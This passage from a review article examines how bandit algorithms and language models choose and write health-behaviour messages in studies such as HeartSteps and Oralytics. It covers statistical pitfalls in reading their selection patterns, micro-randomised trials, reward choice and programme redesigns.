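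| Language model alone | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Hybrid | 3.84 | 4.02 |
| Random templates | 7.11 | 6.72 |
| Bandit with templates | 7.23 | 6.64 |

The language model on its own fell the most, and the hybrid moved slightly ahead of it. Hofer and colleagues explain the changes by saying that people expected more of messages from an approach that sounded sophisticated and were more forgiving of those from a simpler one.

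This does not clearly support transparent selection. Bandit-chosen templates rose by about 0.6 places, but random templates rose by about 0.4 without any learning or clever rule, and the hybrid, which also had a bandit, fell a little. One participant said they would trust the learning system more than "just normal AI" because it had trained on more relevant data, not because anyone could inspect its choices. The researchers explained the approaches in general terms and did not ask participants to examine the bandit's coefficients or its record.

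The evidence is also limited because individual ranks varied widely, with standard deviations of about 2 in most cases, and no comparison group ranked the messages twice without an explanation in between. If everyone had ranked all ten messages without ties, the mean of the five averages would be 5.5. It is 4.9, so some people probably ranked fewer than ten. The shifts in ranking are weak evidence about whether a clinician would trust a programme more after reading its rule.

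### Is the hybrid worth having?

Song and colleagues argue that the hybrid keeps the appeal of the language model's messages and adds an explicit, reproducible rule. They also say it uses fewer tokens (the units of text that language-model providers charge for) and delivers neglected techniques more often.

The bandit's explicit rule is an advantage, although it covers only the choice of technique. Someone with the equations, the data and the random draws could reproduce every choice the bandit made, but not the messages. Simple records of an opaque system can also be informative. The researchers discovered the language model's preference for gain-framing by counting its choices, without access to its workings. However, the count does not show what the model would have chosen if the person's confidence or written reflection had been different. The bandit's rule does show the effect of a change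 in confidence, at least, although in the published version such a change would not alter the order of the techniques.

The hybrid's claimed saving in tokens is doubtful. Its printed prompt presents all four techniques, although Song and colleagues reason that it doesn't have to because the bandit has already chosen one. The prompt also requires the same kind of reasoning and output as the others. A saving compared with the version with history is more plausible, since the hybrid leaves out earlier messages. Song and colleagues don't support either claim with token counts.

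As for wider exploration, several interviewees enjoyed the variety. One thought that people left to choose for themselves would stick to one type of message. Another liked being compared with other people in some moods but thought it could be harmful in others. However, the interviewees received messages from all five approaches, so the bandit was only one source of the variety. Hofer and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, instructing the language model to try a new technique every tenth message.

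The study also lacked an obvious comparison, in which the software picks a technique at random and the language model writes the message. This would make the choice of technique just as explicit as in the hybrid, try all four techniques equally, and produce data that are easier to analyse. The reason to use a more complex bandit is that it should give people better messages while it learns. Here it did not detectably do so in four weeks, and without the random comparison nobody can tell whether its learning added anything to the language model's writing. A team that mainly wants to find out which techniques work might do better with random choice.

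The study offers some reassurance that taking the choice of technique away from the language model does not noticeably reduce how helpful people find the messages. But the participants were students, and patients may respond differently. A warning about heart disease means something else to a person who has just had a heart attack. The hybrid is supposed to be justified by its usefulness to clinicians, which remains untested.

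### Other ways to divide the work

A language model can also check the bandit's choices instead of writing the messages. In *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (Karine and Marlin, 2025), a bandit proposes a message about walking, and a language model decides whether to send it based on something the person has said, such as "I twisted my ankle". Researchers keep full control of the texts, and the bandit does not need extra variables for every possible injury or appointment. Karine and Marlin tested this only on simulated people. In one case, the language model allowed a message to a simulated person who was dealing with anxiety. They counted this as an error because the simulation treated anxiety as a reason someone could not walk, but many clinicians would probably have sent the message too.

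A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025), treats the task as inferring a hidden state, whether the person can walk, from a free-text description. Three language models made the right decision for 88%, 92% and 99.9% of the descriptions. The two less accurate models mostly erred by blocking messages that would have been fine. Filtering messages this way clearly increased simulated people's total steps when they had a 30% chance each day of becoming unable to walk, but made little difference when the chance was 5%.

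But the most accurate language model did not produce the most steps. In the simulation, people respond less as they get used to messages, and the bandit sends too many because it optimizes only for their immediate effect. Mistakenly blocking a harmless message gives the person a break from messages, which may be why less accurate filters led to more steps. A designer who looked only at step totals might wrongly conclude that the weaker models better understood what people wrote.

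A filter also makes the record harder to interpret. When the filter blocks a message, the bandit still learns from that day, counting it as a day without a message. In a real programme, the days without messages would then include many on which people were ill or injured, and a clinician could easily conclude that sending no message makes people walk less. The log would have to record the bandit's proposal separately from the final decision to prevent this mistake.

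HealthGuru reverses the roles that the bandit and the language model had in the exercise study. The bandit picks an activity, such as walking or yoga, and the language model picks the behaviour change techniques and writes the reply. The bandit estimates separate weights for each activity, so the time of day, temperature and weather can change which activity it picks. It learns from the sleep score that a wearable ring records the following night.

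Wang and colleagues gave 16 people HealthGuru for 20 days and a simpler chatbot for 20 days, in varying order. With HealthGuru, people slept 22 minutes longer on average (6.84 hours against 6.48) and had higher activity scores. These are measurements rather than opinions, so they complement the exercise study. But only these two of the eight measures differed significantly, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The simpler chatbot also lacked both the bandit and the theory-based techniques, so the study can't show which of them helped.

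The language model in HealthGuru may also adjust the bandit's suggestion. It can change a run to a treadmill session when it rains, and it offered gentle stretching and yoga to a man who was recovering from COVID and did not want to walk. Both changes seem sensible, but if the bandit still records that night's sleep as a result of walking, its estimate of walking's effect will partly reflect the effect of yoga. Participants also followed only about half of the recommendations, so many of the sleep scores came from nights when the participant had not done the recommended activity.

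### One label, many messages

The exercise study's hybrid separated choosing a technique from writing the message more firmly, since the language model could not change the technique. Even so, the technique's name no longer determines the content of the message. The loss-framing template warns of weight gain, poor sleep and heart problems. One of the hybrid's messages, which the log would also record as loss-framing, begins by recalling how good the person feels after walking to campus. It then mentions losing those moments of relaxation and ends by encouraging them to keep enjoying the benefits.

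With templates, the bandit's estimate for loss-framing describes the effect of one text, while in the hybrid it describes the average effect of everything the language model wrote under that label, for these people on these days. Suppose a clinician sees that loss-framing did well in the hybrid and adds the template warning to another programme. Patients might dislike it, because people in the hybrid had appreciated the friendly reference to their own day. The estimate could also become outdated if the developers switched to a newer language model, even if the bandit and its four techniques stayed the same.

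Wording can also create misleading patterns across contexts, because the language model receives the same context numbers as the bandit. If the model writes gentle warnings for people with little confidence and blunt ones for everyone else, an analysis might find that warnings suit unconfident people, when in fact people simply prefer gentle warnings. A clinician would need to read the messages as well as the record of techniques to notice this.

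Adding scores for features such as gentleness to the analysis does not fully solve the problem, because features of a text tend to occur together. Gentle messages may also be longer or mention the person's exams more often. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates of a text's effect can be badly biased because the text mixes the feature of interest with other information. Their method steers a language model to vary a chosen feature, then statistically corrects for the other information that comes with it.

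Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025), in *Generator-Mediated Bandits*, build the variation in wording into the bandit itself. Their algorithm, GAMBITTS, treats the prompt as the bandit's action and the generated text as the treatment. After the language model writes a message, the software reduces it to a few scores *Z*, for example for optimism and formality. The algorithm has one model of the scores each prompt tends to produce, *f*₁, and another of how the scores affect the outcome, *m*₂. The expected outcome of prompt *a* in context *x* combines the two:

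E[*Y* | *a*, *x*] = ∫ *m*₂(*z*, *x*; θ₂) *f*₁(*z*; *a*, *x*, θ₁) d*z*

The algorithm draws values for the unknown quantities θ₁ and θ₂ by Thompson sampling and picks the prompt with the highest result. If each point of optimism adds 100 steps, a prompt whose messages average 6 for optimism has an expected advantage of 200 steps over one whose messages average 4. When the first prompt produces a message that scores only 3, an ordinary bandit uses the day's result to update its estimate for that prompt, while GAMBITTS uses it to update its estimate for messages with an optimism of 3, whichever prompt they came from.

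Designers can learn *f*₁ before the programme starts by running each prompt many times without sending anyone the results, so GAMBITTS might ease the limit on the number of techniques. In theory, if *f*₁ is accurate and the scores have a linear effect, the algorithm's total shortfall from the best possible choices grows roughly with *d*√*T*, where *d* is the number of scores and *T* the number of decisions. For an ordinary contextual bandit with *C* contexts and *K* prompts, it grows with √(*CKT*). With ten contexts and one prompt for each of the 93 techniques in the full taxonomy, √(*CK*) is about 30, so an algorithm that tracked five scores (*d* = 5) could have a large advantage. This comparison ignores constants and differences in noise, but in simulations, too, adding prompts did not make this version of GAMBITTS noticeably worse.

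How well GAMBITTS works depends on which message features it tracks. Brooks and colleagues simulated a programme for medical interns in which only a message's optimism affected the outcome. GAMBITTS beat ordinary Thompson sampling when it tracked optimism or something closely related, but could do worse when it tracked a feature that had little to do with optimism. They have not tested GAMBITTS with real participants.

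A record from GAMBITTS would also differ for a clinician because it would list the estimated effects of features such as optimism. A clinician could use these estimates to rewrite messages under any technique, but only if the features have clear meanings. Software can also summarise a text as numbers that predict outcomes well but correspond to nothing a person could name, and a clinician could do little with a finding that one of those numbers should be higher.

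## Whether the patterns a learning algorithm shows are real

A clinician can read a selection pattern correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it, because the pattern may come from chance or from how the algorithm gathers data. A bandit algorithm collects a lot of data on techniques that did well early and little on those that did badly.

### Why unlucky techniques stay unlucky

Suppose two messages, A and B, each get people walking half the time. A programme sends each message once, then resends whichever worked, choosing at random if both or neither did. The table shows the average success rate it would record for A after each of the four equally likely outcomes of the first two messages.

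| First try of A | First try of B | Third message | Average recorded rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | A | 0.75 |
| Success | Success | A or B at random | 0.875 |
| Failure | Failure | A or B at random | 0.125 |
| Failure | Success | B | 0 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, so A's recorded success rate is, on average, lower than its true rate of 0.5. B's is too low by the same amount. After a lucky start, A tends to be tried again, which on average brings its recorded rate back toward 0.5. After an unlucky start, it often isn't tried again, so its recorded rate stays low.

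Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the same bias occurs with any algorithm that meets two conditions. First, better results for a technique never make the algorithm less likely to choose it. Second, when the algorithm passes over a technique, that technique's exact results don't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the average recorded result is too low, in expectation, for every technique whose number of tries depends on its own results. They extend the analysis to Thompson sampling, the method in the exercise study.

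The bias can differ between techniques, which matters more to a clinician than a uniform error would. In one simulation by Nie and colleagues, an algorithm chose among three options 500 times. The best option's average soon became accurate because the algorithm kept choosing it, but the averages for the weaker options could stay too low. Someone reading such a record might drop a technique just because its early results happened to be poor. In the exercise study the bias was probably small, since the bandits seem to have been choosing almost at random even after four weeks. The bias is a bigger concern once an algorithm chooses some techniques much more often than others.

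When an algorithm chooses treatments adaptively, standard significance tests can also produce more false patterns and may miss more real ones. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) compares Thompson sampling, an adaptive method, with equal randomisation in simulations. When two treatments were equally good, Thompson sampling produced "significant" differences more than the intended 2.5% of the time, and its confidence intervals missed the true difference too often. When the treatments did differ, its estimates of the difference were biased, and it was often less likely than equal randomisation to detect the difference.

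Studies of adaptive designs often don't evaluate bias or coverage, which is how often confidence intervals contain the true value. A clinician needs both to know how much better one technique is than another. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies. Of those for which each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 evaluated statistical power numerically, 23 of 32 the false-positive rate, 8 of 35 bias, and 5 of 12 coverage.

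### Rerunning HeartSteps without an effect

The HeartSteps activity app ran its selection rule separately for each person, and some of the resulting graphs looked very convincing. For one person, the estimated advantage of sending a suggestion stayed above zero almost from the start. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the rule would have produced equally striking graphs if the suggestions had done nothing. They used a resampling method with four steps:

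1. Fit the reward model to one person's real data. This gives an estimate of how much the person walks anyway, an estimate of what suggestions add, and the leftover variation that the model does not explain.
2. Set the effect of suggestions to zero, but keep everything else, including the person's real locations, earlier step counts and leftover variation.
3. Run the selection rule again from the first day with new random choices. It now learns from simulated step counts that suggestions cannot change.
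4. Repeat this 500 times for every person, and combine one run from each person into a simulated trial.

The researchers called a person's result "striking" if the standardised advantage of sending was above zero on at least 90% or at most 10% of days. To test a context feature such as location, they calculated the share of days on which the advantage was higher with the feature present than with it absent, and used the same cutoffs. In the simulations for this test, they set only that feature's influence on the advantage to zero. Many of the 91 participants lacked enough usable days for one or more of the tests.

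| Pattern | People with enough data | People with a striking pattern | Comparison with 500 simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending looked better nearly always or nearly never | 63 | 18 | About 20% of trials had a more extreme count |
| Sending looked better nearly always | 63 | 17 | More than in any trial |
| Sending looked better nearly never | 63 | 1 | Fewer than in every trial |
| The advantage depended on how variable recent step counts were | 60 | 39 | More than in any trial |
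| The advantage depended on location | 12 | 8 (7 in the paper's summary table) | More than in any trial |
| The advantage depended on engagement with the app | 43 | 4 | Fewer than chance typically produced |

The first row shows why reading these graphs by eye can mislead: the algorithm's random choices alone could have produced 18 striking patterns among 63 people. One reason is that each night's estimate reuses the data from all the earlier nights, so ninety points on the same side of zero are far fewer than ninety separate confirmations. If a person happens to walk more after the first few suggestions, the line can stay above zero for weeks without much new evidence.

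The result is different when the 18 people are split by direction. The simulated trials contained many people for whom *not* sending a suggestion looked better, probably because the rule's threshold, which accounts for future downsides, counts against sending even when a suggestion has no effect. But none contained as many as 17 people for whom sending looked better nearly all the time, so the algorithm does seem to have learned that suggestions helped many people. Ghosh and colleagues made this split as a follow-up to refine the first test, so the result deserves some caution. It did hold when they varied the cutoffs, whereas the combined count was sensitive to them.

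This result is weaker evidence of personalisation than it may seem, because if suggestions help most people most of the time, many graphs will stay above zero even if everyone responds the same way. A programme that sent suggestions to everyone at the same high rate might have served these 17 people equally well. The results for step-count variation and location are more useful for redesign because they concern when to send a suggestion. In most of the striking cases, suggestions appeared to work better when the person's recent activity at that time of day had been steady, or when the person was at home or work. However, the location result comes from only 12 people, because most participants' locations did not vary enough.

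The designers included engagement in the selection rule because they expected it to change the effect of suggestions. In one participant's graph, the advantage was higher on engaged days only 3.7% of the time, and a clinician might have concluded that this person needed suggestions mainly when they were neglecting the app. But simulations in which engagement made no difference often produced scores that extreme for the same person, so the pattern could have arisen by chance. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the team reconsider how it defines engagement, which is sensible because a better measure might still matter.

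They also ran the check for individuals. Of the 18 people with striking overall patterns, 13 had patterns that the simulations rarely or never matched. The other five patterns could easily have arisen by chance, and a clinician could not tell which five from the graphs alone. Testing many people also produces some false positives. With a 5% cutoff, about three of 63 people would pass even if suggestions helped nobody.

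For the person whose advantage depended on steady activity, only one of 500 simulated records was as extreme as the real one. But Ghosh and colleagues plot two of those simulated records, picked at random, and one has a score of 0.088, which is within their cutoff for a striking pattern even though step-count variation had no effect in the simulation.

The method assumes that the reward model is correct apart from the effect being tested. It also keeps most of the context fixed, although a suggestion at noon may change how much someone has walked by three o'clock. Finally, it accounts for randomness in the algorithm's choices but not in who took part, so a pattern can pass the check and still fail to appear in another group of patients.

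*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) applies a similar check outside HeartSteps, to Oralytics, a programme that prompts people to look after their teeth. In two of three example situations, the estimated advantage of a prompt diverged from the estimates in simulations that assumed no effect. In the third, the real and simulated estimates were extremely similar, so the apparent learning was probably chance. The check requires the software's code, its full logs and someone who can simulate the trial, which few clinicians would have readily available.

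### A pattern that could mislead a redesign

The exercise study contains a pattern that a clinician might well want to act on. After the trial, Song and colleagues estimated how each context number changed the ratings of three techniques compared with self-monitoring. A positive number in the table means the technique's rating rises relative to self-monitoring's when the context number increases by one point. Standard errors are in brackets.

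| Context number | Gain-framing | Loss-framing | Social comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on gains (−3 to +3) | 0.152 (0.140) | 0.080 (0.156) | 0.260 (0.164) |
| Confidence (1 to 100) | −0.001 (0.005) | −0.008 (0.006) | −0.010 (0.006) |
| Openness to social influence (1 to 100) | 0.004 (0.004) | −0.001 (0.006) | 0.004 (0.005) |

For a person with an average focus on gains, the model's estimate for social comparison is 0.217 points below its estimate for self-monitoring. Each additional point of focus on gains narrows this gap by 0.260, so social comparison overtakes self-monitoring at about 0.83 points above average (0.217 / 0.260). A clinic could easily turn this into a readable rule that sends social comparison instead of self-monitoring to everyone above that level. The rule would even have a plausible explanation, that people who pursue gains enjoy keeping up with others.

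The evidence for the interaction is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.58, so the true value could be zero. The next table shows what the switch would do for a patient whose focus on gains is 1.5 points above average. The table keeps the average difference at −0.217, though that number is also uncertain.

| True interaction | Change in the patient's rating after the switch |
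|---|---|
| 0.58 (top of the interval) | +0.66 |
| 0.26 (the estimate) | +0.17 |
| 0 | −0.22 |
| −0.06 (bottom of the interval) | −0.31 |

If there is no interaction, the rule would give every patient it affects a message they like less. The clinic might never notice, because once it has switched everyone above the threshold, no similar patients would still be receiving self-monitoring to compare against. It could not tell from an average rating of 3 out of 5 that the old message would have scored 3.2.

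This is also one of nine interactions in the table. If none were real and the nine tests were independent, at least one would still look this convincing about two times in three. Chance has usually inflated the most promising number in such a table, so even a real interaction is probably smaller than it looks. Social comparison also wouldn't be the best choice above the threshold. By the same estimates, gain-framing scores higher there, and social comparison would catch up with it only at about 4.2 points above average, which is off the scale unless the average person scored below −1.

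In another cell of the table, social comparison loses about half a point against self-monitoring as confidence rises by 50 points. This runs against the natural guess that comparison with others mainly helps people who already feel confident, but the estimate isn't significant either. A clinician who had made that guess could dismiss the estimate as noise, while one who expected the opposite could take it as support, and the study can't settle which of them is right.

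More data could help show whether the interactions are real. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, a study would need roughly three times as many ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 0.26. If the true value is half that, it would need about 12 or 13 times as many, or nearly 12,000 ratings. Even with more ratings, some of the apparent interactions may come from the way the language models chose techniques to suit the person's day.

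### Randomising at every decision point

A micro-randomised trial is designed to show clinicians what works when. It randomises each participant again at every decision point, with probabilities that the researchers set in advance. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using the first HeartSteps trial, which had 37 participants and came before the version with a learning algorithm. The app randomised each participant five times a day for 42 days, giving up to 210 decision points per person. Each time, it sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to get up and move briefly with probability 0.3, or nothing with probability 0.4.

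The team chose these probabilities to avoid annoying participants. It wanted people to see about two suggestions a day, but aimed to send three because pilot testing showed that about one a day went unseen while the phone was in a bag or a coat. The app never randomised when the person seemed to be driving or was already walking, so the trial produced no evidence about suggestions at those moments.

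The quantity that the trial estimates is called a causal excursion effect:

β(*t*, *s*) = E[ *Y*ₜ₊₁(sent) − *Y*ₜ₊₁(not sent) | available, *S*ₜ = *s* ]

*Y*ₜ₊₁ is the proximal outcome, here the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes, and *S*ₜ is the moderator under test, such as location. The formula compares sending a suggestion now with not sending one now, among people who are available and in situation *s*, and averages over everything else that has happened to them in the trial. People who have been getting four suggestions a day may ignore one they would have welcomed if they got one every other day, so an estimate from a trial with three suggestions a day may not apply to a programme that sends one a week.

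To estimate the effect, the analyst uses weighted and centred least squares. This means choosing α and β to make the following sum, over all people and decision points, as small as possible:

Σ *W*ₜ [ *Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Z*ₜ′α − (*A*ₜ − *p*) *S*ₜ′β ]²

*Z*ₜ contains things that predict how much the person will walk anyway, such as the previous half hour's steps. *A*ₜ is 1 for a suggestion and 0 for none, and *p* is the probability of sending one. Subtracting *p* centres *A*ₜ, as in the later HeartSteps algorithm. With *p* = 0.6, a sent suggestion counts as 0.4 and an unsent one as −0.6, which average to zero at that sending rate. As in that algorithm, centring protects the estimate against a poor model of how much people walk anyway, so a good choice of *Z*ₜ only makes the estimate more precise. When *p* never changes, the weight *W*ₜ is 1 if the person was available and 0 if not, and Qian and colleagues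 note that centring is then optional.

Weights are essential when the probability of sending a suggestion varies with the person's situation, as it does under a learning algorithm. Suppose that people take 400 steps in half an hour on steady days and 200 on variable days, whether or not they receive a suggestion. If the two kinds of day are equally common and the algorithm sends suggestions with probability 0.8 on steady days and 0.2 on variable ones, the average is 360 steps after a suggestion and 240 without one. Suggestions would then appear to add 120 steps. Weighting each observation by one over the probability of the choice that the app made removes this false effect by bringing both averages to 300.

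Mixed-effects regression, the usual method for repeated measurements, lacks this protection. Qian and colleagues warn that it can estimate these effects wrongly, even in large samples, when a context variable depends on earlier outcomes or interventions. The moderator estimates for the exercise messages came from such a regression, and a person's confidence about exercising could well depend on the previous day's message.

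In the HeartSteps trial, a suggestion increased the step count over the next half hour by about 14% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly no effect to a 31% increase (p = 0.060). The effect faded significantly with time (p = 0.005), from about 66% on the first day to 16% by the middle of the trial. The fitted straight line reaches zero at around day 28 and is negative after that, which would mean that suggestions reduced walking. The negative values may be due more to the choice of a straight line than to what happened in the last two weeks, but a designer can still use the finding that the effect declined, which an average alone would have hidden.

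Such trials can be fairly small when they are designed to detect only an average effect. *A Text Messaging Intervention for Priming the Affective Rewards of Exercise*, a trial protocol, calculates that 89 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.2, assuming 70% availability. It plans to recruit up to 120 to allow for dropouts. Detecting moderators requires much more data. If a yes-or-no moderator splits the decision points evenly, the difference in effect between the two halves has about twice the standard error of the overall average. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would then take about four times the data, or some 356 participants, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 16 times the data. A trial designed to detect an average effect will therefore often be far too small to identify when the messages work.

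A micro-randomised trial also has a drawback for participants, because it keeps sending the weaker options until the end, while a bandit gradually stops sending them. The limits on the sending probability in the later HeartSteps rule are a compromise between the two. The review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* illustrates another combination, in which a bandit selects the persuasive strategy within a micro-randomised trial. If the probability of sending a message were fixed, the trial could give a clean estimate of whether sending one helps, though comparisons between the bandit's strategies would still need correction.

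### What the algorithm is rewarded for

A pattern can be real, replicable and properly estimated, and still concern the wrong outcome. The exercise bandit, for example, learned only from helpfulness ratings. Suppose a warning is rated 2.9 and gets 30 people in 100 to walk, while a cheerful message is rated 3.7 and gets 25 in 100 to walk (these numbers are invented). The bandit would learn to stop sending warnings, and its record would correctly show that people find the cheerful message more helpful. A clinician who assumed that the higher-rated message also got more people walking would choose the less effective one. Song and colleagues suggest that later studies measure motivation and activity daily, for instance with a wearable device, which could show whether real messages follow this pattern.

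Measured behaviour is a better reward, but it does not remove the problem. Qian and colleagues give several reasons why a component may change its proximal outcome without improving the distal one. The effect may be too small to matter, the supposed causal path may be wrong, or people may compensate, for example by walking when the app suggests it and then walking less in the evening. A programme that learned only from the 30 minutes after each suggestion would count every such walk as a success.

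The gap is wider when the two outcomes are different things. BariFit, a programme for people who have had weight-loss surgery, includes reminders to record what they eat. The proximal outcome for these reminders is whether a person records any food that day, and the designers expect recording to help people eat less and so keep the weight off. Even if a selection pattern showed exactly which reminders get people to record their food, a clinician would still need separate evidence that recording affects weight.

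When researchers measure the outcome could also change which technique appears to work best. The HeartSteps team chose a 30-minute window because it thought that 15 minutes might not give people time to act on a suggestion, while an hour of ordinary activity might obscure the effect of a two-minute stretch. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, an analysis of a trial in cardiac rehabilitation, uses the steps taken in the 60 minutes after a message. *Personalizing digital mental health* uses mood three hours after a therapy-based text message. Each choice is defensible, but a 30-minute window would miss any benefit of a message that prompts someone to plan a walk for the next day.

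Researchers can test whether a selection rule improves a longer-term outcome by randomising people once, at the start, to different rules. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports such a trial, with 7,711 people in the analysis. In the first month, average daily steps rose by 676 in the group with a learning algorithm, 467 in the random group, 440 in the fixed group and 390 in the control group. In the second month, the increases over the original level were 490, 353, 354 and 289, respectively. The learning group's lead over the random group shrank from about 209 steps a day to 137.

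That is more direct evidence of benefit than any selection pattern, but it tests the programme as a whole. An algorithm could beat random choice by finding the message that works best on average, even if every pattern it recorded for weekends, moods or locations were noise. A clinician who wanted to use one of those patterns in another programme would still need evidence for that pattern.

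## How teams have used such patterns to redesign interventions

Several research teams have used data from one version of a health programme to design the next. Most of the people who examined the data were researchers with full access to it, and some of these researchers were also clinicians. None of the teams discussed here compared a redesign made with selection patterns against one made without them, so their work can't show whether the patterns led to better designs.

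### Oralytics and the late prompts

The team behind Oralytics, the toothbrushing programme, had little information when it designed its first algorithm. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), it had advice from experts in oral and behavioural health, and data from an earlier study that tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days. That study sent no messages, so its data could not show how people would respond to a prompt. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how the team tried a pilot version on 10 people in spring 2023. The main trial began that autumn and enrolled 79 people for 70 days each.

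Twice a day, the algorithm in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* decided whether to send a prompt, based on the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many prompts they had received lately and whether they had opened the app the day before. The paper identifies two patterns that held up when compared with simulations that had no effect built in. Prompts seemed to help in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app. They seemed not to help in the morning when someone had been brushing almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A dentist could turn this into a rule that reserves prompts for evenings when people have been brushing poorly.

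The clearest change to the programme came from a simpler check, in which Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) compared prompt times with brushing times (*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*). The app had scheduled prompts using the brushing times that participants gave before the trial, and it never updated those times. In 47.6% of the 1,808 mornings and evenings with both a prompt and a brushing session, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. When the prompt came first, it arrived an average of 2.2 hours before brushing.

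A prompt that arrives after brushing can't improve that session, so a clinician who sees a low estimated effect in some situation may be seeing the result of people brushing earlier than they had said they would. The algorithm's context did not include the time between prompt and brushing, so nobody could have discovered this problem from its coefficients.

The redesigned programme predicts each person's brushing time from their past behaviour and schedules the prompt at

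*I* = μ̂ − α σ̂

Here μ̂ is the predicted time, σ̂ is its uncertainty, and α sets how much earlier the prompt goes out for a given uncertainty. With α = 1 and a predicted time of 8:00, the prompt would go out at 7:30 if the uncertainty were half an hour, but at 6:00 if it were two hours. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) had already evaluated uncertainty-based scheduling on brushing times from 68 participants in the 2023 trial. Gullapalli and colleagues found that a simple linear model did better than a decision tree or a neural network. On the old data, its prompts would have arrived in the three hours before brushing about 52% of the time, compared with 43% for the fixed times.

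The team then used the new timing in a randomised trial. Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of scheduled times fell within three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% for the times participants had given. This is encouraging, but the gains were statistically significant only for windows of three hours or more, and someone may well forget a prompt that came three hours ago. The comparison may also favour the new timing, because prompts were sent only at the new times, and a prompt that leads someone to brush soon afterward moves the brushing closer to the scheduled time.

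These results measure timing rather than brushing quality. UCLA's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, the trial's registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 230 adults. Half receive digital coaching plus ordinary instruction, and half receive only the instruction. The trial can show whether the whole package improves brushing over 19 weeks, but not how much the new timing contributes, because nobody is randomly assigned to the old timing.

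The patterns about evenings and poor brushing may have influenced the redesign less. The team had planned to use its analysis of them in the next phase, but Gullapalli and colleagues describe a trial that sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5, regardless of the person's situation. The registry entry instead describes reinforcement learning that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts. If Gullapalli and colleagues' description is complete, the team kept the lesson about timing but set aside the learned rule for whom to prompt.

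### HeartSteps and its changing goal

HeartSteps is a clearer example of a pattern shaping a later selection rule. In the first trial, suggestions seemed to lose their effect after several in a row, so the research team added recent dosage to the algorithm.

But much else changed at the same time. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, the team moved from Michigan to Seattle, recruited people with raised blood pressure and replaced a discontinued activity tracker. It also added app engagement, which the first trial had not measured, to the algorithm's context. Comparing results from the two versions would therefore not show whether accounting for dosage helped.

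The third version aims to improve how people feel about physical activity, whereas the second tried to increase their steps over the next half hour. The team changed the goal because behavioural research suggested that such feelings matter more for staying active in the long run. They could not have got this idea from selection patterns in HeartSteps, because the earlier trials had not measured those feelings. The team also rewrote the walking suggestions to pair walking with something pleasant.

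*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm for ADAPT, a trial that uses the HeartSteps app and has a similar goal. The researchers planned to start the trial in fall 2026, with 75 people using the algorithm for 36 weeks. The algorithm can send up to 12 suggestions a week, but a survey measures people's feelings about activity only once a week, so the algorithm has to infer which suggestions contributed to each score.

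Liu and colleagues built the algorithm around a causal diagram based on expert knowledge. One route in the diagram represents the benefit of a suggestion. The person looks forward to being active and walks more, which improves their feelings about activity by the next survey. Another route represents the burden. Too many suggestions, or badly timed ones, lead the person to use the app less and find it less useful, which harms their feelings about activity a week after the benefit would appear. An algorithm that accounted only for effects within the next half hour, or even by the next survey, could miss this harm.

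A behavioural scientist could examine such a diagram and object to an arrow without understanding the algebra. Clinicians can therefore review part of the design before the programme treats anyone, whereas they can see a selection pattern only afterward. But the diagram also restricts what the algorithm can learn. If the experts leave out an important variable, such as pain, the algorithm may never learn that it matters.

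The algorithm's starting estimates come from an earlier trial. Liu and colleagues update most of them as each participant's data come in, but they fix the formula that estimates how useful the person finds the app, because the data on burden are too sparse to revise it reliably. That formula combines app use, wearing the tracker and survey responses. It is a richer measure than the engagement variable that Ghosh and colleagues suggested reconsidering, though their analysis may not have prompted the change. If the earlier trial's data on burden were misleading, the new algorithm will not correct the resulting error.

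### Simulation between deployments

Teams usually can't run a trial for every design decision, so they often simulate the alternatives first. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* sets out a procedure in five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of how the intervention, the person's situation and the outcomes affect one another.
2. Gather data from earlier versions or similar studies.
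3. Identify what those data lack, such as a new kind of message, and fill the gaps with experts' estimates.
4. Build simulated participants who respond to the intervention and differ from one another as real people do.
5. Vary the uncertain assumptions and see which candidate algorithm still does well.

After the trial, the team updates the simulated participants with the new data and repeats the process. For example, if a programme adds messages about sleep and no earlier trial has tested such messages, the team might simulate no effect, a small effect and a moderate effect. If one algorithm performs best only when the effect is moderate, a cautious team might choose another that does reasonably well in all three cases.

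The team also has to decide how to measure success, which is partly a clinical question. The algorithm with the highest average score may do little for the people who struggle most, so the procedure also lets teams compare scores at the 25th percentile. In simulations based on the 2023 Oralytics trial, an algorithm that learned from everyone's data together achieved an average brushing score of 69.7, compared with 69.4 for one that learned separately about each person. At the 25th percentile, the scores were almost the same (43.05 and 43.02).

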